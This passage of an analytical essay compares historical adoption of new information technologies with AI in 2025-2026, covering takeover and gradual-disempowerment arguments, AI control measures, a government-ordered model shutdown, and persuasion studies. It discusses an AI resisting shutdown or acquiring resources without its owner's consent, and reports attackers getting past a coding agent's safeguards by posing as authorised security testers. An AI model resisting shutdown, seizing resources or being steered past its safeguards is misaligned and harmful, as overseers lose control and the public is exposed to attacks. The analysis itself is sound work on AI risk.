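Adoption can be slow even when no one obstructs it. Electric motors were available for decades before many factories had good reason to install them. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to existing factories that still worked, which were unprofitable to replace however good the new design was. Electricity from the big utilities also became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because changes in regulation freed the utilities from town governments. Between 1919 and 1929, electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

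Electronic trading similarly needed a new rule, and James needed a club whose owner already made money from statistics. In Kantorovich's case, the change came too late to be of much use. According to a colleague whom Gardner quotes, Kantorovich never gave up on reforming Soviet prices, and a Communist Party congress eventually declared that reform necessary. The congress took place in 1986, the year he died and five years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

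## Arguments about whether the pattern extends to AI

Each newcomer in the ten cases was either a group of people or a program that did one job. Advanced AI may be neither, so people disagree about how much of this history applies to it.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the belief that AI will be an exception into three claims. The first is that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at nearly every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity took decades. The historical cases offer little evidence about the first two claims, which concern how capable AI will become. They are relevant to the third, because Gosplan and the British hospitals both had a better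 method available for years and changed much less than the method's inventors hoped.

In a short version of the argument on American radio in 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that people have power over other animals, such as gorillas, because people are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than people could be very powerful relative to us. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the comparison evokes helplessness but leaves out what the machine can do and how that becomes power over people who may oppose it.

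### Why AI might stay subordinate

Grace thinks the gorilla argument misreads human history. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks and furniture from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and from trading with strangers. An AI that was merely as clever as a person, and had no access to those discoveries or to trade, would be about as powerful as Alice.

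She makes the same point about inventions. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to produce a superweapon by itself. It would more likely sell its work, and its owner would keep the money, just as Digital kept everything that XCON saved.

Grace also applies the argument for AI takeover to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, and a large corporation can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, corporations should be on course to take control of the future from humanity, but they cause some harm and people mostly keep them in check. One could reply that corporations are made of people, who can rein them in. Grace answers that the argument about AI must then include this difference.

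That demand is fair, but people who expect a takeover can probably meet it. A company staffed by AI may have nobody to resign in protest or talk to a journalist. Corporations also haven't always stayed in check. The English East India Company began as a trading firm in 1600, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and had more than 150,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century. The British government took over its territory only in 1858. Most of the company's soldiers were Indian, which fits Grace's view that power depends on allies, but needing allies did not stop the company from ruling Bengal.

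The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out that the world's most powerful people are not its smartest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, accepts this but replies that powerful people hire smart ones. It argues that a president can't become a great physicist but can employ all the physicists he needs, and that computers will be able to hire both people and other AIs. But the president can hire physicists because he already has a budget and the legal right to sign contracts, so the example supports Patel's point at least as much as the reply.

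One can agree with Patel and still expect AI to win in business. A company run largely by AI could gain trust by selling good products cheaply and paying its bills. It would then grow at its rivals' expense, as Capital One did, without any single program outwitting the rest of the world.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the sceptical view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its environment. In their account, people lose control when a very capable AI first gains power and then uses it against human interests. Alignment research, which tries to give AI acceptable goals, deals with the second step, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first.

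Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose for controlling AI are ordinary engineering. A program gets access only to the files and accounts its task requires, and an automatic circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set limit. People audit it before they use it, monitor it afterwards, and design the system so that they can undo its important actions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because usually either that person ends up approving decisions without checking them or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

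In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that many limits on an AI's power are external to it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a much better MYCIN would still not have been allowed to prescribe drugs.

*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think elections and similar events are too random for anyone to forecast much better than people already do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes both predictions as already false or about to be. The best models have probably caught up with superforecasters, but they do not yet have a meaningful lead. Persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which models tried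 to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

They also say that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who are using AI. Their critic objects that this is true by definition, because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team that includes it. The critic cites chess as a precedent. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov went on to argue, until at least 2017, that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. According to the essay, the person had stopped being useful by about 2013.

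Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case in which speed matters unusually much. The critic answers that AI has also overtaken people at predicting the shapes of proteins and proving certain theorems, where lack of speed was not what held people back. The critic is right about capability, but chess is an odd precedent for a loss of power. Programs have been better than every human player for about two decades, yet people still run the tournaments, ban players from consulting the programs, and award the prize money to human players.

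Since then, the sceptics have put more stress on how much change AI will bring. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will determine how fast that change happens. When someone predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, for example, a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they also want to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

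This argument is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay. If rules and approvals prevent a capable AI from gaining power, relaxing them to get drugs sooner may also weaken control over the AI. For example, requiring a doctor's signature on a prescription both delays a program and restrains it. Kapoor and colleagues would presumably keep the approvals that matter, but someone has to work out which ones those are, under pressure from everyone who would profit from dropping them.

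### AI as another bureaucracy

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, who estimated how long an optimal Soviet plan would take to compute, compare AI with older institutions in *AI as Social Technology*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that markets, bureaucracies and language models all reduce a complicated world to summaries that people can use. Prices and census categories are examples of such summaries.

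Every summary leaves something out, and some people gain from the omission. Nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain into bad until the blend just qualified for a better grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed, but it was hard to organise against what looked like a technical standard.

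Some writers expect AI to replace officials and carry out a leader's orders exactly. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials spend much of their time choosing between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. During the Depression, for example, the American agency that ran public works had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately, and no calculation could settle that choice.

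Subordinates would also learn to mislead the program. Soviet factory managers successfully misled Gosplan for decades. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, and the officials have learned to adjust the statistics. If the leaders ask a language model for its assessment instead, officials can write their internal documents to influence it. Farrell and Shalizi don't claim to know whether the leaders or the officials would gain.

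The argument about goals shows that AI can't find the right answer by calculation, but not that AI won't get to decide. A minister choosing between housing and tanks has no formula either, and still makes the choice. A government could give that choice to a program, whether or not doing so would be wise.

A government could also replace its staff with AI too early. One of the two writers asked a person close to DOGE, the Trump administration's campaign to cut the civil service, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person said it didn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026. This person was ready to clear out existing staff for a system that did not exist yet, whereas Gosplan withheld decisions from a method that worked on small problems.

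### Why AI might be different

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an argument from sheer numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Suppose that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations, and that one copy working at human speed needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing used for training could instead run

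10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky estimated that there could be several hundred million copies of an AI system. He argued that this many copies would be dangerous if they aimed to take control, even if none was cleverer than a person.

Grace partly agrees. She thinks the outcome depends on the total amount of new cognitive work and how much of it the AIs direct towards gaining power. AIs that together were slightly more capable than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She also expects AI to be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing written knowledge. She calls the risk of extinction a reasonable concern, but does not see why anyone would think extinction overwhelmingly likely.

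Copying AI systems would remove some of the obstacles that earlier programs faced. Many expert systems did not last after their developers left, a problem that an AI does not have if it can maintain itself or train its replacement. But identical copies may also make identical mistakes, in which case asking a million of them is no better than asking one. Quantitative funds had a similar problem in August 2007, when they had made far fewer separate bets than their managers thought.

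An AI that works across many fields can also do more of each job. In the ten-hour job that illustrated Amdahl's formula, a narrow program that did its part instantly still left seven hours of work for a person. If a broader AI can also handle six of those hours, such as letters, scheduling and paperwork, the person has one hour left. The maximum speedup rises from 1.43 times to 10 times, even though the AI is no better than the narrow program at the original task.

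Most of the unsuccessful newcomers could only give advice, whereas an AI agent with a bank account and a login can buy things, hire people and publish, just as a hedge fund can place trades without seeking approval for each one. Karnofsky suggested that such AIs could earn money, recruit human allies and secure computers, which would give them their own complementary resources. But someone has to open an AI's first account, and the authorities can close it, much as SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market with a single order.

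In *Tool use and intelligence*, Baumann discusses this problem with a fellow researcher, Lukas Gloor. Baumann starts from a view similar to Grace's, that people have the advantage over lions because of weapons, which took thousands of years of shared effort to develop. Gloor answers that tools increase the rewards of intelligence. In the Stone Age, a superintelligence might run out of electricity before it achieved anything. Today it would find many tools within reach that a lion could not use at all, and in a hundred years it might find even more.

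Grace and Gloor therefore draw opposite lessons from nearly the same example. Gloor's lesson is the better guide to AI that people have already connected to their banks, laboratories and offices. MYCIN's developers gave up their first plan because it meant linking three hospital computer systems, and far fewer computers are isolated now. Baumann accepts that a smarter-than-human AI might become dominant, but thinks it would have uneven access to people's tools. It could read Wikipedia, but it might not learn what nobody has written down, and some tools require a body. He also expects machines to overtake people in one field after another, which would give people more time to respond.

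People who expect AI to take over can also cite precedents, including the Norman conquest of England and the Spanish conquest of Mexico. These show that a small group can sometimes take over a much larger society, but lists of such conquests leave out most of the small groups that tried and lost.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A company has to keep its workers, and a government needs citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices and army. If AI does that work, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want, even if the laws stay the same. This can happen without any AI seeking power, as each organisation replaces a few people at a time because AI is cheaper or its rivals have done so.

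People would still have votes, savings and the right to complain, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these to weaken as well, because the economy, politics and culture affect one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for favourable laws, and media made by AI can change what voters want.

Some oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison. Their governments can fund themselves with oil money without taxing citizens much, and many give citizens little say in government. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If the comparison holds, how much say people keep may depend heavily on the rights they have before AI becomes the main source of income.

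Aghion and Tirole's model shows how influence could shift inside a single organisation. In the earlier example, the subordinate settled 45% of decisions when he was informed 90% of the time and the boss half the time. If the subordinate is a program and the boss notices that it is usually right, she may investigate less, until she is informed only 10% of the time. The program's share then rises to

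(1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 81%.

Her formal authority has not changed. To regain it in practice, she would have to start investigating again, and by then her skills might have faded or, like many mortgage lenders, she might have too few skilled staff.

This makes absorption look less safe for the incumbent. Digital absorbed XCON and kept control of it, but XCON handled only one step in a large business. None of the six incumbents that held off a newcomer came to depend on that newcomer for most of their decisions, so those cases can't rule out the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

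Formal authority can give an institution little real control. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than nine in ten employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days Altman had returned, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board. Altman had loyal colleagues, which a program may not have. But a government that relied on AI to pay salaries and run its supply lines could find it just as hard to carry out a decision to switch it off.

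### Where the three views part

The three views disagree on at least four points, and different historical cases bear on each:

| Point in dispute | AI stays subordinate | AI takes over | People lose influence gradually | Relevant cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will people hand over decisions? | Only with safeguards | AI may not need them to | Yes, a few at a time | Credit scores, Vietnam analysts |
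| Where will AI get money, staff and legal standing? | From owners, who set limits | It can earn or take them | From owners, who profit | CAT scanner, High-Flyer |
| Can people take decisions back? | Yes | No, AI would resist | In law, but less and less in practice | Pentagon analysts, mortgage lenders |
| How long will it take? | Decades | Possibly months or years | Years or decades | Electric motors, New York Stock Exchange |

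In the historical cases, people handed over small decisions, such as individual loans, much more readily than large ones, such as how to fight in Vietnam. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument if the large decisions stay separate from the small ones, but they may not. A bank that automates every loan decision has automated most of its lending policy, even if its directors still vote on the policy once a year.

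An AI acting without its owner's consent would start with even fewer complementary resources than EMI, which lost the market for its own CAT scanner. High-Flyer is a more encouraging precedent for such an AI, because the fund used its trading profits to buy chips and start an AI company, but it had a legal owner who could sign for the chips. An AI working for General Electric would have all of the company's resources from the start. Whether AI can supply its own resources therefore matters a great deal for a takeover but hardly at all for gradual disempowerment.

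The Pentagon could take influence back from its systems analysts in 1969 partly because the armed services had hired analysts of their own. Mortgage lenders would find it harder to do without their software because they let the skills it replaced decline. This suggests that an organisation can reverse a decision to use AI as long as it still employs people who can do the work. Keeping those people costs money every year, but their value is apparent only when something goes wrong.

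Slow adoption is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems. Electric motors in American factories and electronic trading in New York both spread slowly for years, then changed their industries within about a decade. If AI follows the same course, adoption could suddenly speed up once a regulator or a competitor removes the main obstacle.

The takeover view differs most clearly from the other two on whether a newcomer would resist being shut down. The only precedent for such resistance in the ten cases is from the sixteenth century, when Cortés defeated the army that came to arrest him and recruited its soldiers. No modern newcomer tried to stop people from shutting it down. XCON couldn't have tried, and the Pentagon analysts accepted their smaller role.

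## How AI's record in 2025 and 2026 compares

By late 2026, AI models had outdone the best people at several important tasks, millions of people had signed up for agents that can act on their behalf, and the American government had forced two leading models offline. Current AI can therefore be checked against the conditions that mattered in the ten historical cases, such as how much of the job the newcomer could do, whether it could act without permission, and who owned the money and equipment. Most of the evidence is less than a year old, so it shows only early effects.

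### Mathematics

Proving a theorem doesn't require a factory, a licence or a patient. Other mathematicians have to check the proof, but whether the theorem is true doesn't depend on anyone's authority. If a lack of authority and resources is what usually holds back better information processors, AI should have met the least resistance in mathematics.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes the same analysis as finding that, of the 95 problems in the top 300 resolved in 2026, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88 and people alone resolved seven. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge,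 an Anthropic employee, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The biggest single batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 372 results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the figures from which the table is calculated:

| | Number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
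| Problems OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 | 100% |
| Results published | 372 | 9% |
| Problems fully solved | About 234 | 6% |
| Results with a complete proof that a computer can check | About 156 | 4% |

The model produced nothing worth publishing on more than nine in ten of the problems. But Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost only $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find by searching.

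The model also drew on human work. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a reaction from the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognised a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. This fits Grace's point that a clever person in the Stone Age could do little without other people's discoveries, but a language model starts with most of those discoveries available to it.

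The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and complained, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the sentence was widely mocked, but it does identify why AI had so much influence so quickly, which is that nobody had to ask for the work. Kantorovich could not use his prices until Gosplan agreed to them, whereas OpenAI needed only a list of problems and somewhere to post the answers.

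Tim Santens, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, expects mathematics to undergo "a massive transformation". Universities still award the degrees and hire the professors, so by the strict definition AI hasn't displaced them yet, just as electronic trading displaced the specialists but not the New York Stock Exchange. Even so, mathematics is the clearest case of AI resembling the historical successes, and it changed in months, whereas the exchange took about five years.

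So far, the effect outside mathematics is almost zero. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to emerge once people or other AI systems understand and apply the new ideas.

### Laboratories and the wider economy

Most research has steps that a computer cannot finish. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall contrasts a proof, which can be checked against formal rules, with a prediction about what a protein does, which has to be tested in a living system.

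*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 British and American scientists. On average, they reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work in 33 hours, or about 1.2 times as fast. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output.

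About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Amdahl's formula would predict this when only the thinking gets faster.

The survey may include too many frequent AI users because the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, and people are not very good at estimating how much time they save. A growing backlog also shows where the delay is without showing that discovery has failed to speed up. A laboratory that used to have ten ideas and test five might now have thirty and test six. Its backlog has grown from five to 24, but it is doing more experiments and can pick the six most promising ideas out of thirty.

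In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, and the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to clarify, check or revise the output. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

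James Zou, a Stanford data scientist whom Hall interviewed, says that the automated laboratories where AI could run experiments can mostly do some kinds of chemistry, that work with animals is much harder, and that the equipment can be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders. So people are working on the bottleneck, as Coey predicted. For now, though, experimental science looks more like the Leeds diagnostic program, which still needed a registrar to press on the patient's abdomen, than like an electronic exchange.

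The economic figures are less impressive still. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate the effect of data-centre construction on GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count towards American output, and the net gain in GDP was around 0.3%. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the gain to 0.6%.

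Those numbers measure what people spend on AI, and the simulation deliberately leaves out any effect of AI on productivity. Furman thinks there are some early signs of such an effect, but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI, and find that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all.

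Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, and models have improved a lot since. New technologies also take a long time to show up in national statistics. Electric motors, for example, had very little visible effect on the productivity figures of 1910. AI's effect on the economy as a whole currently looks like that of the historical failures, but it would look the same if AI were an early success.

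### Permission to act

MYCIN could only print advice, whereas current AI agents can send an email or buy a train ticket if somebody gives them access to an account.

Many people have been willing to try AI agents. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is a little under 3% of the two countries' population. On 2 December OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

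People can set up an account without providing a credit card, and neither company has said how many users let an agent spend money without asking first. The 10 million is therefore an upper limit on how many Muse users in those two countries had given it that authority by then.

There is even less information about companies. Most American firms barely use AI, so they cannot be leaving it many decisions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Microsoft sells such models, and its customers may not follow this advice. In the fields with better evidence, AI's permissions are narrow, as with Man Group's trading ideas and Utah's prescription renewals.

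People who ignore the rules can give an agent far more freedom. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks and government bodies. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, summarises the company's findings. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only four to six times in each cycle. The attackers got past the agent's safeguards by pretending to be a security company doing authorised tests.

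This is more permission than any adviser in the historical cases had, and it resembles credit scoring more than the failures. Choosing a train ticket is the kind of small decision that a boss in Aghion and Tirole's model loses little by delegating. Even the hackers kept a few decisions for themselves, presumably the important ones. On large decisions, such as what a government's budget should be for, AI is still in about the same position as Enthoven's analysts on Vietnam, in that people hear its advice but it has no authority to decide.

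### Who owns the money

None of the historical newcomers had anything like the money now behind AI. Even Medallion holds only about $10 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, adds up the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company:

| Year | Combined capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About $97 billion |
| 2025 | More than $400 billion |
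| 2026 (projected) | More than $800 billion |

If construction continues as planned, investment in American AI data centres will total about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of GDP than the country's canal, railway, electricity, motorway or telecommunications booms took.

The companies that make the leading models earn much less than this. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's was about $14 billion in February 2026, by the companies' own figures. Both are probably much higher now, since Carollo and colleagues describe growth among such firms as extremely fast. But Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre campus at about $41 billion. At its end-of-2025 rate, OpenAI's entire revenue would have paid for about half of one campus a year, if the company had no other costs.

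So the developers rent much of their computing power, and the companies they rent it from increasingly borrow to build it. In 2026 the five companies' capital spending was set to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a growing separation between the computers' users and their owners. Property companies, infrastructure funds and private equity investors put up part of the money, and banks and private credit funds lend the rest.

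Much of the industry therefore depends on the patience of people who cannot easily judge its prospects, which was LTCM's problem in 1998. If they withdraw before the revenue arrives, the data centres will remain but may change owners. Furman's simulation suggests that the American economy could absorb the loss. If data centre construction and the gains in AI shares both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, well short of a recession. The country doesn't yet depend on AI spending the way Bengal depended on the East India Company.

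In terms of capital, AI companies look like the successful cases. They have or can rent the complementary resources that EMI lacked, and they face no capacity limit like Medallion's. Like XCON, the models themselves own nothing, and whatever they earn belongs to a company whose directors and lenders decide how to spend it.

### The power to stop a model

A US government order in June 2026 tested whether an existing institution could still shut down a leading AI system. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

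The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, almost three weeks after the order.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said afterwards that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. No American law required approval. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, treats the controls as unprecedented.

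OpenAI then agreed, at the government's request, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) was describing the arrangement as licensing in practice, although the administration had not published its rules. That month, Stan (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official saw the same tool, export controls, as a way to restrain the companies in future (*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

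The episode closely resembles SEBI's order against Jane Street. The Commerce Department sent a letter, and one of the most capable AI systems in the world was off within hours. The department didn't need a better model than Anthropic's, or even a clear legal theory, to do this.

The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the order achieved little because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with broadly similar hacking skills, stayed on sale throughout, and that a trained model is a file anyone can send across a border in seconds. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because in the test the commentary cites, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and an earlier version of Mythos had done so more often. The second point is right about models whose makers have given them away. Anyone who downloaded DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 can still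 run it, whatever any government orders. But serving the biggest models to millions of users also takes a great many chips, and the data centres that house them are easy to find.

The commentary also notes that the shutdown took one of the best available tools away from people fixing serious flaws in important software. Before the order, a project at Anthropic had used a Mythos model to find more than 10,000 such flaws. A government that turned off a diagnostic program in 1975 would have inconvenienced almost nobody. Shutdowns will presumably become more disruptive as more people rely on the models, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

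Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These promises follow a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, and it's too early to tell whether the auditors will be able to stop anything.

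For now, incumbents can stop an AI company about as easily as they stopped the challengers in the historical cases. Stopping an AI capability is harder, because several companies in at least two countries have it.

### Persuasion

A newcomer that needs someone else's permission may be able to get it by persuasion, as Fairbank and Morris eventually did with Signet. Enthoven failed, despite having a good argument about attrition.

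Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how persuasive AI is. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot on 3,160 people. The chatbot covertly argued against each person's opinion of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point.

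The results are compatible, because Velez and colleagues also tested a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly, and this moved opinion by 21 points. AI is very persuasive when someone discusses the question with it directly, and much less so when it slips the argument into conversations about other things. Perhaps the policy seldom came up, or people paid little attention when it did. Either way, the finding is reassuring about secret manipulation by an everyday assistant, at least over two months and on one kind of topic, but less so about a program that openly invites people to discuss an issue.

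Nobody measured such an advantage in any of the historical newcomers, so AI may be better placed in this respect than all of them, including those that succeeded. But both studies tested members of the public, who gave up at most a small donation or an opinion, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to an earlier charity experiment also applies. A minister or general asked to hand over decisions has more to lose, and has advisers who will argue the other side. If an official's support for giving up some of her authority stood at 10 out of 100, a conversation that raised it by 21 points would still leave her opposed, at 31.
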